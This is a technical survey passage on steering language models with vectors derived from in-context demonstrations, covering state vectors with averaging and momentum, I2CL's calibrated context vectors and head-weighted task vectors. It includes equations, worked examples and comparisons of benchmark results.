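where $e_i$ gives the direction in which output $y_i$ should move to reduce the error, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. If a token's key stands for the training input and its value for the error signal, the two sums match. The head then behaves as if the demonstrations had trained its weights from $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}$ to $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}} + \Delta W$.

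### The state vector and how it enters the model

Li and colleagues hypothesise that the first $L$ layers carry out this learning as they process the demonstrations, and that the later layers apply the result to the query. They therefore collect the attention outputs $a^1, \dots, a^L$ at the last arrow and join them end to end:

$$\mathcal{V}_N^L = a^1 \,\|\, a^2 \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, a^L$$

This is the state vector after $N$ demonstrations. Using the first 14 layers, which worked best on average in Llama-2-7B, it has 57,344 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a task vector. The model then runs on a new query without demonstrations, and the stored attention outputs replace those at the last arrow in each of the first $L$ layers. The remaining layers run normally.

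Injecting the stored attention outputs unchanged has exactly the same effect as injecting a task vector. The arrow token starts from the same vector in both runs. Injection makes its attention output in the first layer the same too, so the MLP, which uses only that token's activation, also gives the same output. The arrow's activation after the first layer therefore matches the one from the run with demonstrations, and the same argument applies to every layer up to $L$. The activation that reaches layer $L+1$ is the task vector of Hendel and colleagues. Any gain over the task vector must come from changing the stored outputs before injecting them.

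Attention outputs are worth refining because they depend partly on the dummy query. Each output is the product of a set of weights and $q$, rather than the weights alone, and it includes the dummy query's term, $W_{\mathrm{ZSL}}\,q$. If the dummy query is "Plum", the state vector contains some information about plums. In a test with 100 demonstration sets and 100 dummy queries, Li and colleagues found that accuracy varied more with the dummy query than with the demonstrations.

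### Averaging over the arrows

A prompt with ten demonstrations contains eleven arrows, and every one of them follows an input that the model has to answer. At the arrow after the fifth input, for instance, the model has seen four complete demonstrations and is about to predict the fifth answer. So a single run already provides state vectors for several queries. Li and colleagues average them and call this inner optimization:

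$$\overline{\mathcal{V}}_N^L = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \mathcal{V}_i^L$$

where $\mathcal{V}_i^L$ is the state after $i$ demonstrations. The idea comes from "model soups", in which researchers average the weights of several trained networks. In the experiments, Li and colleagues averaged only the last seven state vectors, because the early ones, with few demonstrations before them, performed poorly.

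Suppose that a state vector had two numbers, one for the task and one for whatever remains of the current query, and that four successive arrows gave these invented values:

$$\mathcal{V}_1 = (2, 1), \quad \mathcal{V}_2 = (4, -1), \quad \mathcal{V}_3 = (6, -1), \quad \mathcal{V}_4 = (8, 1)$$

The average is $(5, 0)$. The query part cancels, but the task part is 5, down from 8 in the last state, because the average weights early and late states equally.

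### Adding momentum

If each state is a set of partly trained weights, the difference between two neighbouring states is the update made by the demonstration between them:

$$E_i^L = \mathcal{V}_i^L - \mathcal{V}_{i-1}^L$$

Momentum is a standard refinement of gradient descent that carries over part of the previous updates into each new one, which smooths out their fluctuations. Li and colleagues apply it to the differences and add the result to the averaged state vector:

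$$\widehat{\mathcal{V}}_N^L = \overline{\mathcal{V}}_N^L + \mathrm{opt}\big(E_2^L, \dots, E_N^L\big)$$

They do not write out the function $\mathrm{opt}$, but they state that it retains half of the earlier momentum at each step. In its usual form this means $m_i = \tfrac12 m_{i-1} + E_i$, with the last $m_i$ as the result. For the invented states, the calculation runs:

| Step | Difference $E_i$ | Momentum $m_i$ |
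|---|---|---|
| From $\mathcal{V}_1$ to $\mathcal{V}_2$ | $(2, -2)$ | $(2, -2)$ |
| From $\mathcal{V}_2$ to $\mathcal{V}_3$ | $(2, 0)$ | $(3, -1)$ |
| From $\mathcal{V}_3$ to $\mathcal{V}_4$ | $(2, 2)$ | $(3.5, 1.5)$ |

Adding the last row to the average gives $(8.5, 1.5)$. The task part is now slightly larger than in the last state, so momentum has made up for the task part lost in averaging. It has also brought back some of the query part, so only an experiment can show whether the combined vector works better.

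### Combining up to 100 examples

Demonstrations may also be too numerous for one prompt. For that case Li and colleagues propose a procedure in two stages, which they call divide-and-conquer. With 100 examples in ten groups of ten, it would work like this:

1. In each group $g$, pick one example $(x_g, y_g)$ at random. Use the other nine as demonstrations and $x_g$ as the dummy query, and extract the group's state vector $\mathcal{V}^{(g)}$.
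2. Build a new prompt from the ten chosen examples, now with their answers, and add a fresh dummy query $x_d$.
3. Run the model on this prompt. At the arrow of each example, replace the attention outputs in the first $L$ layers with that group's state vector.
4. Extract the state vector at the last arrow and use it like any other.

If $S$ stands for extracting the state vector at the last arrow of a prompt, the final step computes

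$$\mathcal{V}_{\mathrm{agg}} = S\big(x_1 \to y_1, \dots, x_{10} \to y_{10},\, x_d \to \;\big|\; \mathcal{V}^{(1)}, \dots, \mathcal{V}^{(10)}\big)$$

where the vectors after the bar are the ones injected at the earlier arrows. The longest prompt contains ten demonstrations and a dummy query, although all 100 examples have contributed.

The simpler alternative is the plain average, $\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_g \mathcal{V}^{(g)}$, which weights every group equally. In the two-stage procedure, the model's attention heads determine how much each group contributes to the last arrow.

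Li and colleagues compared averaging with divide-and-conquer on four tasks with 10 to 100 examples, and reported the results only as curves. Both methods started below ordinary ICL and improved as the number of examples grew. Divide-and-conquer was worse than averaging with few examples and better with many. If each group contains ten examples, its poor start makes sense, because ten examples form a single group and the second prompt then has only one demonstration. The pattern was similar on two further tasks and with a larger model, Llama-2-13B.

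Most of their tasks hardly need the procedure, because a hundred pairs like "wallet → wallets" take up several hundred tokens and Llama 2 can process 4,096. The procedure is more relevant to a task like AG News, where each input contains a headline and the first few sentences of a news article.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes a variant that also injects a vector at every arrow. It keeps the demonstrations in the prompt and replaces each arrow's activation with a task vector extracted for the same task. On Llama-13B and Pythia-12B, this gave consistently higher accuracy than changing only the last arrow. Both experiments suggest that it is useful to put task information at the earlier arrows, since attention can carry it from there to the last one.

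### The main results

Li and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and GPT-J on 12 datasets. In four, the model has to change the form or meaning of a word. In one, it translates English words into French, and in the other seven it recalls facts or, in AG News, identifies the topic of an article. Each run used ten demonstrations and one dummy query, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The researchers used a development set to choose $L$ for each task and repeated the experiments with five random seeds, each with its own sample of demonstrations.

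The main results are averages over six of the tasks. In the columns marked "kept", the ten demonstrations stayed in the prompt and the vector was used in addition to them, so the entry for no vector is ordinary ICL.

| Method | Llama-2, no demonstrations | Llama-2, kept | GPT-J, no demonstrations | GPT-J, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 0.3 | 72.5 | 3.0 | 55.8 |
| Function vector | 22.8 | 65.8 | 24.4 | 54.9 |
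| Task vector | 53.7 | 71.8 | 35.6 | 54.7 |
| State vector, averaged | 63.9 | 73.0 | 41.5 | 56.4 |
| State vector, averaged, with momentum | 65.2 | 73.8 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Without demonstrations, the best state vector reaches 90% of ICL accuracy on Llama-2-7B and 79% on GPT-J. Averaging accounts for most of the improvement over the task vector. Momentum adds 1.3 points on Llama-2-7B and 2.4 on GPT-J.

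On GPT-J, the method looks better on the six tasks in the main comparison than on all 12, where the best state vector averages 49.7, or 68% of ICL's 73.1. The losses are large on easy tasks such as forming the past tense, which GPT-J does correctly in 96.9% of cases with demonstrations, 63.1% with the function vector and 45.9% with the state vector. The function vector also outperforms the best state vector on capitalization, plurals and capital cities in GPT-J. On Llama-2-7B, the 12-task averages are 76.3 for the state vector and 83.1 for ICL, and momentum improves on averaging by only 0.3 points.

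The function vector's score on Llama-2-7B may be too low. Li and colleagues say they built it from the ten most influential heads, while Yang and colleagues used 100 for the same model, following a list that the function vector's inventors released. Its results were also uneven, with 98.6% on capitalization and 0.1% on naming a person's occupation.

The best state vector trailed ICL by more in Llama-2-13B than in Llama-2-7B. On the three tasks for which Li and colleagues report both models, the state vector averaged 57.4 and ICL 72.2 with Llama-2-13B, compared with about 65.5 and 70.3 with Llama-2-7B.

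### Less variation between seeds

The individual tasks show where the gains come from. These are the accuracies on Llama-2-7B without demonstrations, with the standard deviation over the five seeds:

| Task | Task vector | Averaged | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 56.2 ± 2.8 | 61.0 ± 1.0 | 60.4 ± 0.7 |
| English to French | 63.2 ± 3.6 | 66.5 ± 2.2 | 67.5 ± 1.8 |
| Person to instrument | 61.8 ± 8.4 | 67.4 ± 2.6 | 68.7 ± 1.6 |
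| Person to occupation | 27.9 ± 15.2 | 42.7 ± 4.2 | 45.6 ± 5.9 |
| Product to company | 55.5 ± 20.1 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | 71.3 ± 3.6 |
| Landmark to country | 57.8 ± 26.3 | 81.0 ± 1.7 | 77.7 ± 1.8 |

On Landmark-Country, averaging task vectors raised the mean by 23 points and cut the standard deviation from 26.3 to 1.7, so some of the individual vectors must have worked well and others hardly at all. The three tasks with the least stable task vectors account for more than three quarters of the total gain from averaging, so averaging helps mainly by avoiding bad vectors. Someone who could test several task vectors on labelled examples and keep the best would probably gain less from averaging.

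The stabilising effect is common but not universal. On AG News, the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B rose from 1.3 with the task vector to 5.5 with averaging and 8.3 with momentum. It also rose for GPT-J on AG News and on capital cities.

Momentum has a less consistent effect than averaging. On Llama-2-7B it improved performance on four of the six tasks and reduced it on the other two, and most of the average gain came from Product-Company. Li and colleagues also applied momentum directly to task vectors, but this didn't improve average performance. They suspect that task vectors vary too much for momentum to work.

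### Replacing demonstrations or adding to them

With the demonstrations kept in the prompt, the state vector with momentum scores 73.8 on Llama-2-7B, slightly above the 72.5 of ICL. This setting saves no tokens, and the model runs at 96–99% of the speed of ICL. Without the demonstrations, the same kind of vector makes inference about three times as fast but lowers accuracy by seven points.

The state vector does have an advantage over older vectors as a supplement to demonstrations. Injecting a task vector or function vector into a prompt with demonstrations lowered the six-task average in both models, while injecting the state vector raised it by 1.3 points on Llama-2-7B and 1.6 on GPT-J. Averaging over several queries and demonstrations may give the last arrow a slightly better summary of the task than a single pass does.

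Li and colleagues also tested the state vector on ordinary questions. When asked "What instrument did X play?", with a musician's name for X, Llama-2-7B produced the expected answer within five tokens in 8.7% of cases without a vector and 67.3% with one. Two other wordings scored 69.0% and 70.3% with the vector, close to the 68.7% in the arrow format. The vector from this task therefore transferred well to new wordings, unlike the in-context vectors that Brumley and colleagues tested on natural text. Li and colleagues give only single examples for other tasks. With an English-to-French vector, the model answered "What is the meaning of biography?" with "It is biographie", which translates the word instead of giving the definition the user asked for.

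### Other optimizers in place of momentum

If successive states really behaved like weights during gradient descent, other well-known optimizers should improve them too. Li and colleagues put Adagrad, RMSprop and Adam in the place of momentum. All three adjust the step for each weight according to the size of its past gradients. The results are again averages for Llama-2-7B over the six tasks:

| Optimizer applied to the differences | No demonstrations | Demonstrations kept |
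|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| Adagrad | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| RMSprop | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Adam | 6.7 | 10.6 |

(With the demonstrations kept, the momentum score here is 72.2 instead of 73.8. The ICL score in the same comparison is 71.0 instead of 72.5, so the lead is about the same.)

These optimizers started from an averaged state vector that scored 63.9 and made it much worse. With RMSprop, the model could no longer do the tasks even with ten demonstrations in the prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that state vectors differ from weights updated by gradient descent. They also say they could not search all the optimizer settings, so badly chosen step sizes may explain some of the damage.

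The way these optimizers work suggests another explanation. Suppose the difference between two states is $(2, 0.02)$. Adam's first step divides each gradient by its own size, so the direction becomes roughly $(1, 1)$. A number that hardly changed between the states then counts as much as one that changed a hundred times more. This does little harm in ordinary training, because the optimizer computes a new gradient after each step and can correct an overshoot. The differences between state vectors come from a run that has already finished, so the optimizer gets no new gradients to correct an overshoot.

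Momentum may succeed for a reason that has little to do with gradient descent. In its usual form, with half of the earlier momentum retained, the term that it adds for four states works out as

$$m_4 = \mathcal{V}_4 - \left(\tfrac12 \mathcal{V}_3 + \tfrac14 \mathcal{V}_2 + \tfrac14 \mathcal{V}_1\right)$$

This is the last state minus a weighted average of the earlier ones. Adding it pushes the vector further in the direction the states were already moving. That would help whenever states drift steadily as demonstrations accumulate, whatever causes the drift. Li and colleagues found such a drift when they reduced the state vectors to two dimensions with PCA. Vectors from the same position in the prompt formed a cluster, and the clusters moved in a consistent direction from one position to the next. The first position's cluster lay well apart from the rest.

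### What is left of the analogy

One weakness of the derivation, independent of these experiments, is that dropping the softmax removes the competition between tokens. With the softmax, three tokens with equal scores each have a weight of 1/3, and adding a fourth with the same score reduces each weight to 1/4. A new demonstration therefore changes the contributions of the earlier demonstrations and the query, whereas in the simplified formula it only adds a term.

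A more serious problem is that the attention formula has no step that compares a prediction with an answer. In gradient descent, the error signal $e_i$ depends on how far the output is from the correct answer. Its counterpart in the attention formula, $W_V x'_i$, is a fixed transformation of a token's activation. The sum would have the same form even if the prompt contained no demonstrations. A trained model might have learned values that act like errors, but the algebra cannot show that it did.

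Li and colleagues acknowledge that their definition rests on specific assumptions and lacks a rigorous theoretical foundation. They also cite two 2023 papers that revise the original theory, one to account for the order of layers and the other for the number of training examples in a batch. The order of layers matters because gradient descent sends errors backwards from later layers to earlier ones, while a normal run passes information only from earlier layers to later ones.

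A later theory avoids the simplified attention altogether. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $A(x)$ be the attention output for a token $x$ without the context and $A(C,x)$ the output with it. They show that removing the context and changing the weights by

$$\Delta_x W = \frac{W\big(A(C,x) - A(x)\big)\,A(x)^\top}{\|A(x)\|^2}$$

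leaves the output exactly the same. To check this, multiply $\Delta_x W$ by $A(x)$. The factor $A(x)^\top A(x)$ cancels against the denominator and leaves $W(A(C,x) - A(x))$, which is just what the context had contributed. The result holds with the softmax in place, and among all changes that match the MLP's input in this way, this one alters the weights least.

So a context can have the same effect as a change of weights, but the change depends on $x$, and a different token needs a different one. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a single state vector can serve every query, as it is supposed to. The theorem also requires the attention output with the context, so it describes what the demonstrations do but gives no way to predict it. Dherin and colleagues extend the result to models with a residual stream, where the update also includes a vector that they compare to task vectors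 and function vectors.

They then add the tokens of the context one by one and write the successive weight changes as steps of gradient descent. In a remark on this result, they point out that any sequence of additive changes can take that form. For a change $G_i$, it is enough to define the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\tfrac1h\,\mathrm{trace}\big(G_i^\top W\big)$$

whose gradient is $-G_i/h$. A step with learning rate $h$ then adds exactly $G_i$. The same applies to state vectors, since $\mathcal{V}_i = \mathcal{V}_{i-1} + E_i$ by definition. Calling $E_i$ a gradient is therefore always possible and proves nothing about learning. The interesting question is whether the steps reduce one common error, such as the model's error on the demonstrated task.

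The implicit updates follow a relevant objective in at least one case, which Dherin and colleagues work out by hand. They take attention without the softmax, use inputs and outputs of a linear function as demonstrations, and choose suitable values for all the weights. The model's prediction then equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the squared error over all the demonstrations. This proves that such a model can implement gradient descent, but it doesn't show that a language model trained on text does so. For attention with the softmax, they have only experimental evidence that the updates follow a relevant objective, and it also comes from linear functions.

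Even this favourable case gives little support for using momentum. Momentum combines successive steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced, whereas in this case all the demonstrations contribute to a single step from the original weights.

The theory is still useful as a heuristic. It led Li and colleagues to average state vectors and examine their differences, and readers can judge both ideas by their results without accepting the theory.

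### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since found much smaller gains from averaging. Kwon and colleagues tested the averaged state vector, without momentum, on eight text classification tasks with up to 30 demonstrations. They used the inventors' code and chose the number of layers with 32 labelled examples per task. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | No demonstrations | Task vector | State vector, averaged | ICL |
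|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 60.4 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 75.9 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 59.2 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 83.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 70.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 68.9 | 69.8 | 84.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.7 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 85.8 |

On average, the state vector beat the task vector by 0.5 to 2.4 points on four of the five models and trailed it by 0.4 on the fifth. It scored 7.7 to 15.0 points below ICL. Differences on individual tasks were sometimes much larger. On LLaMA-2-13B, the state vector was almost nine points better than the task vector at sorting encyclopedia entries into categories but almost 13 points worse at recognising hate speech.

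Part of the difference from the original results comes from the scoring. Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, such as "positive" and "negative", and their prompts include cues like "Sentiment:", so a model can do fairly well with no demonstrations. Li and colleagues accept any token as an answer and use only an arrow as a cue, so their models start near zero. On AG News, their Llama-2-7B went from 0% without a vector to 52.0% with the averaged state vector. In Kwon and colleagues' newer test, the same model went from 72.4% to 74.4%. This suggests that much of what the vector supplies is information about the kind of answer expected, which the newer test already provides.

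Kwon and colleagues were testing their own method, which uses a linear map to compute a new vector for each query and adds it at the final layer. This method beat the state vector on average in all five models, by 2.9 to 9.2 points. They describe the state vector method as adding the stored outputs to the model's activations, whereas Li and colleagues replace the activations. This may be only loose wording, since the tests ran on the original code.

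Yang and colleagues compared state vectors with their learned task vectors on a sentiment task in Llama-2-7B. The learned vector was more accurate at every layer, but the test put the state vector at a disadvantage because they injected each vector at one layer at a time, and a state vector normally replaces the attention outputs of many layers at once. They also timed the whole procedure, from producing the vector to evaluating it, which took 91 seconds for the state vector and 58 for the learned vector, even though only the learned vector requires training.

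## Implicit in-context learning: averaged activations with learned weights

The state vector method uses fixed rules for averaging and momentum. *Implicit In-context Learning* (I2CL), from a group at Rutgers University, also averages activations from demonstrations, but then trains a few numbers that control how much of the average enters the model. I2CL learns four of these numbers per layer, or 128 for a model with 32 layers.

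### One average from separate runs

I2CL runs the model on each demonstration separately, with the answer included. At the last token it records what each layer adds to the residual stream, which is the combined output of the attention heads and the output of the MLP. If $a_{i,\ell}$ and $m_{i,\ell}$ are these outputs for demonstration $i$ at layer $\ell$, the method computes

$$\bar a_\ell = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N a_{i,\ell}, \qquad \bar m_\ell = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N m_{i,\ell}$$

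These averages together form the "context vector", which for Llama-2-7B is really a set of 64 vectors.

The order of the demonstrations cannot affect the context vector, because each demonstration is run separately and the activations are then summed. Order can affect an averaged state vector, because the activation at each arrow depends on all the demonstrations before it.

Separate runs also have a drawback, because the model can't compare demonstrations. The pair "2 → 4" fits doubling, squaring and adding two. In an ordinary prompt, a second pair, "3 → 9", lets the model settle on squaring. I2CL processes the two pairs separately and averages their activations. That average could still favour squaring if the model had represented every rule that fits each pair, but not if it had represented only the most obvious one.

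### Mixing the average into the query

When the model processes a query, I2CL changes what each layer adds to the residual stream at every token $t$:

$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \big(\lambda^a_\ell\,\bar a_\ell + \beta^a_\ell\,a_{\ell,t}\big) + \big(\lambda^m_\ell\,\bar m_\ell + \beta^m_\ell\,m_{\ell,t}\big)$$

Here $a_{\ell,t}$ and $m_{\ell,t}$ are the query's own attention and MLP outputs. Setting every $\lambda$ to 0 and every $\beta$ to 1 gives an ordinary zero-shot run. A negative $\lambda$ subtracts part of the average.

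Suppose $\bar a_\ell = (2, 0)$ and the query's own attention output is $(1, 3)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the layer adds $0.5(2, 0) + 0.8(1, 3) = (1.8, 2.4)$. The first term, $(1, 0)$, is the same for every query and token. I2CL therefore adds a fixed vector at each layer, much as an in-context vector does, but it learns a strength for each layer and rescales the model's own outputs.

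The Rutgers group finds the coefficients by gradient descent, with the model's weights fixed. They call this calibration. If $v$ is the context vector and $c$ stands for all the coefficients, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P(y \mid x, v, c)$$

where $D$ is the same set of demonstrations that produced $v$, so the method needs no further labelled data. Training starts from $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$ and makes 100 passes over the demonstrations.

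With so few examples, the coefficients could easily fit accidents of the data. To make them less sensitive to small changes, the group adds random noise to the residual stream during calibration, once after the attention output and once after the MLP output:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\,\|h\|\,\eta$$

The entries of $\eta$ are independent standard normal numbers, and $\gamma$ is 0.001. A vector of 4,096 such numbers has a length of about 64, so each addition of noise moves the activation by about 6% of its own length. At $\gamma = 0.01$ it would move by 64%. On the tests described next, average accuracy was 72.2% without noise, 75.1% with $\gamma = 0.001$ and 40.5% with $\gamma = 0.01$. The last figure is below the accuracy of the unmodified model.

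### Nine classification tasks

The main test used Llama-2-7B and nine text classification tasks, with up to 500 test items each and five random seeds. Each run had five demonstrations per class, except on DBPedia, a 14-class topic task, where GPU memory allowed only one per class. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Adapted ICV | I2CL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
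| SST-2 (sentiment) | 83.0 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 94.4 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 27.0 | 26.0 | 33.5 | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| MR (film reviews) | 73.6 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 87.7 | 93.2 |
| TREC (type of question) | 50.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| AG News (topic) | 70.2 | 79.7 | 72.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 |
| DBPedia (topic) | 72.0 | 89.5 | 73.6 | 90.2 | 96.6 |
| EmoC (emotion) | 41.8 | 44.6 | 49.2 | 63.7 | 75.5 |
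| HateSpeech18 | 54.2 | 67.7 | 60.6 | 69.9 | 70.2 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 51.4 | 58.6 | 56.6 | 73.8 | 52.6 |
| Average | 58.1 | 66.2 | 64.4 | 75.1 | 76.4 |

I2CL beat the other vectors on every task and came within 1.3 points of ICL on average. The gap is that small largely because of Subj, a two-class task on which ICL did hardly better than guessing. Over the other eight tasks, I2CL averaged 75.3 and ICL 79.3. I2CL trailed ICL most on EmoC, by almost 12 points, and by between 5 and 7 points on SST-2, MR and DBPedia.

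The in-context vector's score is weak evidence of how well ICVs work in their usual role. Building an ICV requires pairs of texts that differ in some wanted property, and classification data contain no such pairs. The Rutgers group adapted the method by treating each input as the negative text and its answer as the positive one. A news story and the word "Sports" differ in length, form and almost everything else, so the difference between their activations can hardly isolate the task. The group did give the ICV one advantage by tuning its strength by hand for each task and reporting the best result. On AG News the best strength was 0.0001, the lowest they tried, which suggests that the vector contributed little there.

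I2CL's accuracy was also close to ICL's on other models. On GPT-J, both averaged 68.1%, but the task vector beat I2CL on three of the nine tasks, and I2CL scored below zero-shot on TREC. On GPT2-XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, I2CL averaged 61.6% and ICL 57.2% over seven tasks. For Llama3-8B, the paper reports averages of 81.3% for ICL and 81.2% for I2CL, but the individual scores average 72.2% for both methods.

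### How much comes from the vector and how much from training

When the group replaced the context vector with random noise, average accuracy dropped to 34.6%, so the vector's content matters. They did not report the accuracy of calibration alone, with no context vector and only the model's own outputs rescaled.

A good part of I2CL's improvement over zero-shot may come from training on labelled answers, since two ordinary training methods that use no context vector did almost as well with the same few demonstrations. LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, reached 73.2%, and IA3, which learns factors that rescale activations, reached 73.0%. I2CL did slightly better with far fewer trained parameters, 128 compared with about 262,000 for IA3 and 4.2 million for LoRA.

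Random labels in the demonstrations hardly changed how useful the context vector was, but scrambling the demonstrations' words or leaving out cues such as "Review:" made it worse. Random labels during calibration undermined the method. These results, too, suggest that the vector carries the subject matter, the format and the set of possible answers, while the coefficients help the model connect inputs with the right answers.

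The coefficients also worked with context vectors made from new demonstrations, so one calibration per task is enough. The clearest figures come from an artificial task in which the model labelled random strings "A", special characters "B" and random numbers "C". Llama-2-7B scored 32.6% with no demonstrations, 66.2% with ICL and 86.5% with I2CL. I2CL still scored 86.4% with the same coefficients and a context vector computed from unseen demonstrations.

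I2CL was also less sensitive than ICL to poor demonstrations. The researchers sampled 20 sets of demonstrations and picked the one with which ICL did worst on held-out data. With that set, ICL lost about 7% on the evaluation data and I2CL lost about 0.5%. Some of this difference comes from choosing the set for its bad effect on ICL, and a set chosen for its bad effect on I2CL might have given a different result.

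Applying I2CL while keeping the demonstrations in the prompt raised average accuracy on eight tasks from 75.2% to 82.0%. Most of the gain again came from Subj, where accuracy rose from 52.6% to 89.8%. Average accuracy on the other seven tasks rose from 78.4% to 80.8%.

### Which parts of the method matter

The group removed or changed parts of I2CL one at a time. These are averages over the same nine tasks on Llama-2-7B:

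| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.1 |
| Attention outputs only | 67.0 |
| MLP outputs only | 70.3 |
| Whole activations instead of the two outputs | 56.8 |
| First third of the layers only | 58.2 |
| Middle third only | 64.1 |
| Last third only | 64.0 |
| Last token only | 66.8 |
| Adding the average with positive strength, no rescaling | 63.6 |
| Average and query weights that sum to one, with a joint scale | 71.4 |

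When I2CL injects only at the last token, as the task vector does, it scores about as well as the task vector did in the main test. Much of I2CL's lead therefore depends on injecting at every token of the query. Injecting whole activations does worse than no intervention, probably because each one already contains everything earlier layers added, so injecting them at every layer counts the same information many times. The group suggests that this accumulation makes calibration difficult.

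The last two rows show that flexible coefficients help. In the full method, several of the learned $\lambda$ values were negative, and on AG News the values fluctuated from layer to layer. Someone setting a single strength by hand would not find this pattern.

### Transfer between tasks

Coefficients from different runs of the same task resemble each other, so the group used them to recognise related tasks. For a new task, they calibrate as usual and compute the cosine similarity $s_i$ between its coefficients and those of each known task. They keep the tasks with a similarity above 0.8 and weight them by

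$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i/0.5}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.5}}$$

They then average the stored context vectors and coefficients with these weights and calibrate again, starting from the averages. Since the similarities all lie between 0.8 and 1, no task's weight can be more than about 1.5 times another's, so the weighted average is close to a plain one.

Only SST-5 and MR had more than one similar task. Transfer raised SST-5 from 39.1% to 43.2% and MR from 87.7% to 90.0%. The gain on SST-5 exceeds the standard deviation across seeds, and the gain on MR is about equal to it. But SST-2 and MR consist of film reviews from the same source, so the benefit may come from having more labelled reviews. Transfer between less similar tasks was uneven and sometimes worked in one direction but not the other.

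### I2CL on newer models

Woo and colleagues included I2CL and in-context vectors in their comparison on 12 classification tasks:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-2-27b-it | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 73.5 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| ICV | 74.5 | 82.2 | 60.4 |
| Task vector | 71.3 | 81.5 | 66.0 |
| I2CL | 74.6 | 82.7 | 64.9 |
| ICL | 78.6 | 87.9 | 68.5 |

I2CL now recovers only about a tenth of ICL's gain on Gemma, a fifth on Llama and half on Qwen. The average for Llama combines large gains and losses on individual tasks. I2CL raised accuracy on AG News from 58.8% to 83.3%, but lowered it on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 76.6% to 68.8%, and on SST-2 from 90.8% to 86.3%. Applying a vector to every token of every query can evidently reduce accuracy on a task that the model already does well.

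### A weight for each attention head

The Rutgers group suggested that separate strengths for individual attention heads might improve I2CL. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, learn such weights, though they start from the function vector, which gives every selected head a weight of one. Selecting heads by their average score across tasks may also leave out a head that matters a great deal for only one task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), for example, averages scores over 37 tasks.

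Saglam and colleagues keep all the heads. For each task they compute the average output $\bar a_{\ell,j}$ of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ over prompts with demonstrations, and they add a separate vector at each layer:

$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell,j}\,\bar a_{\ell,j}$$

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so there are 448 weights $\omega_{\ell,j}$ to learn. The name "learnable task vector" can be misleading, because training adjusts only these weights, and the head outputs still come from demonstrations.

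Averaging removes what differs between prompts, but it can't remove unhelpful content they all share. Suppose two heads have average outputs $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 2)$, where the first number helps with the task and the second interferes. Their plain sum is $(4, 4)$. Weights of 2 and −2 give $(4, 0)$, which keeps the useful part and cancels the interference. A sum with equal weights could not cancel it, whichever heads were selected.

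To learn the weights, Saglam and colleagues use prompts $\tilde p$ whose demonstrations have shuffled answers, and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde p}\big[-\log P(y \mid \tilde p, v)\big]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer to the query. The shuffled demonstrations are meant to hide the task, so that the model has to get it from the vectors. For each task they collected 10,000 samples.

They tested GPT-J on 15 tasks, including translation, antonyms, factual recall and finding a name in a sentence. Their accuracies average out as follows:

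| Vector added | No demonstrations in the prompt | Five demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 42.5 |
| Function vector | 24.5 | 53.3 |
| Averaged state vector | 25.2 | 54.1 |
| Task vector | 26.3 | 53.4 |
| ICV | 31.1 | 55.2 |
| Weighted heads | 41.2 | 65.6 |

The weighted vectors had the highest score in 29 of the 30 comparisons, and in 19 their lead over every other method was statistically significant. The second column is probably not ordinary ICL, because the language tests are described as using demonstrations with shuffled answers. The table therefore cannot show how close the weighted vectors come to correct demonstrations. Even with five shuffled demonstrations and no vector, GPT-J named an athlete's sport correctly in 85.5% of cases, presumably because any list of sports shows that the answer is a sport.

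It also does not isolate the effect of the weights, because the function vector enters at one layer, whereas the weighted vectors enter at every layer and use every head. Saglam and colleagues wrote their own versions of three of the older methods. For the task vector and state vector, they treated the line break before "A:" as the separator, although the colon is the last token before the answer. That choice may have lowered both scores.

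A second set of experiments used small GPT-2 models trained from scratch to predict the outputs of mathematical functions from examples. These models fail on prompts longer than those they saw in training. Adding weighted head outputs kept the error low on longer prompts and required learning only 96 weights. The function vector helped somewhat with linear functions, and the ICV increased the error. Because the examples stayed in the prompt throughout, the results are evidence that the vectors can preserve a numerical task, but they don't show that the vectors can replace its demonstrations.

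Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, offer a better comparison with ICL. Their method, SITE, also learns one number per head, but it mixes instead of adding:

$$o \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,t$$

Here $o$ is the head's own output at the last token of a zero-shot prompt, $t$ is its average output over 50 prompts with ten demonstrations each, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Training takes 400 steps and sets 1,024 values of $\alpha$ for Llama-3.1-8B. The tests on that model cover 57 short tasks from the function vector project and three harder benchmarks: ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), MMLU-Pro (expert knowledge) and Big-Bench Hard (reasoning).

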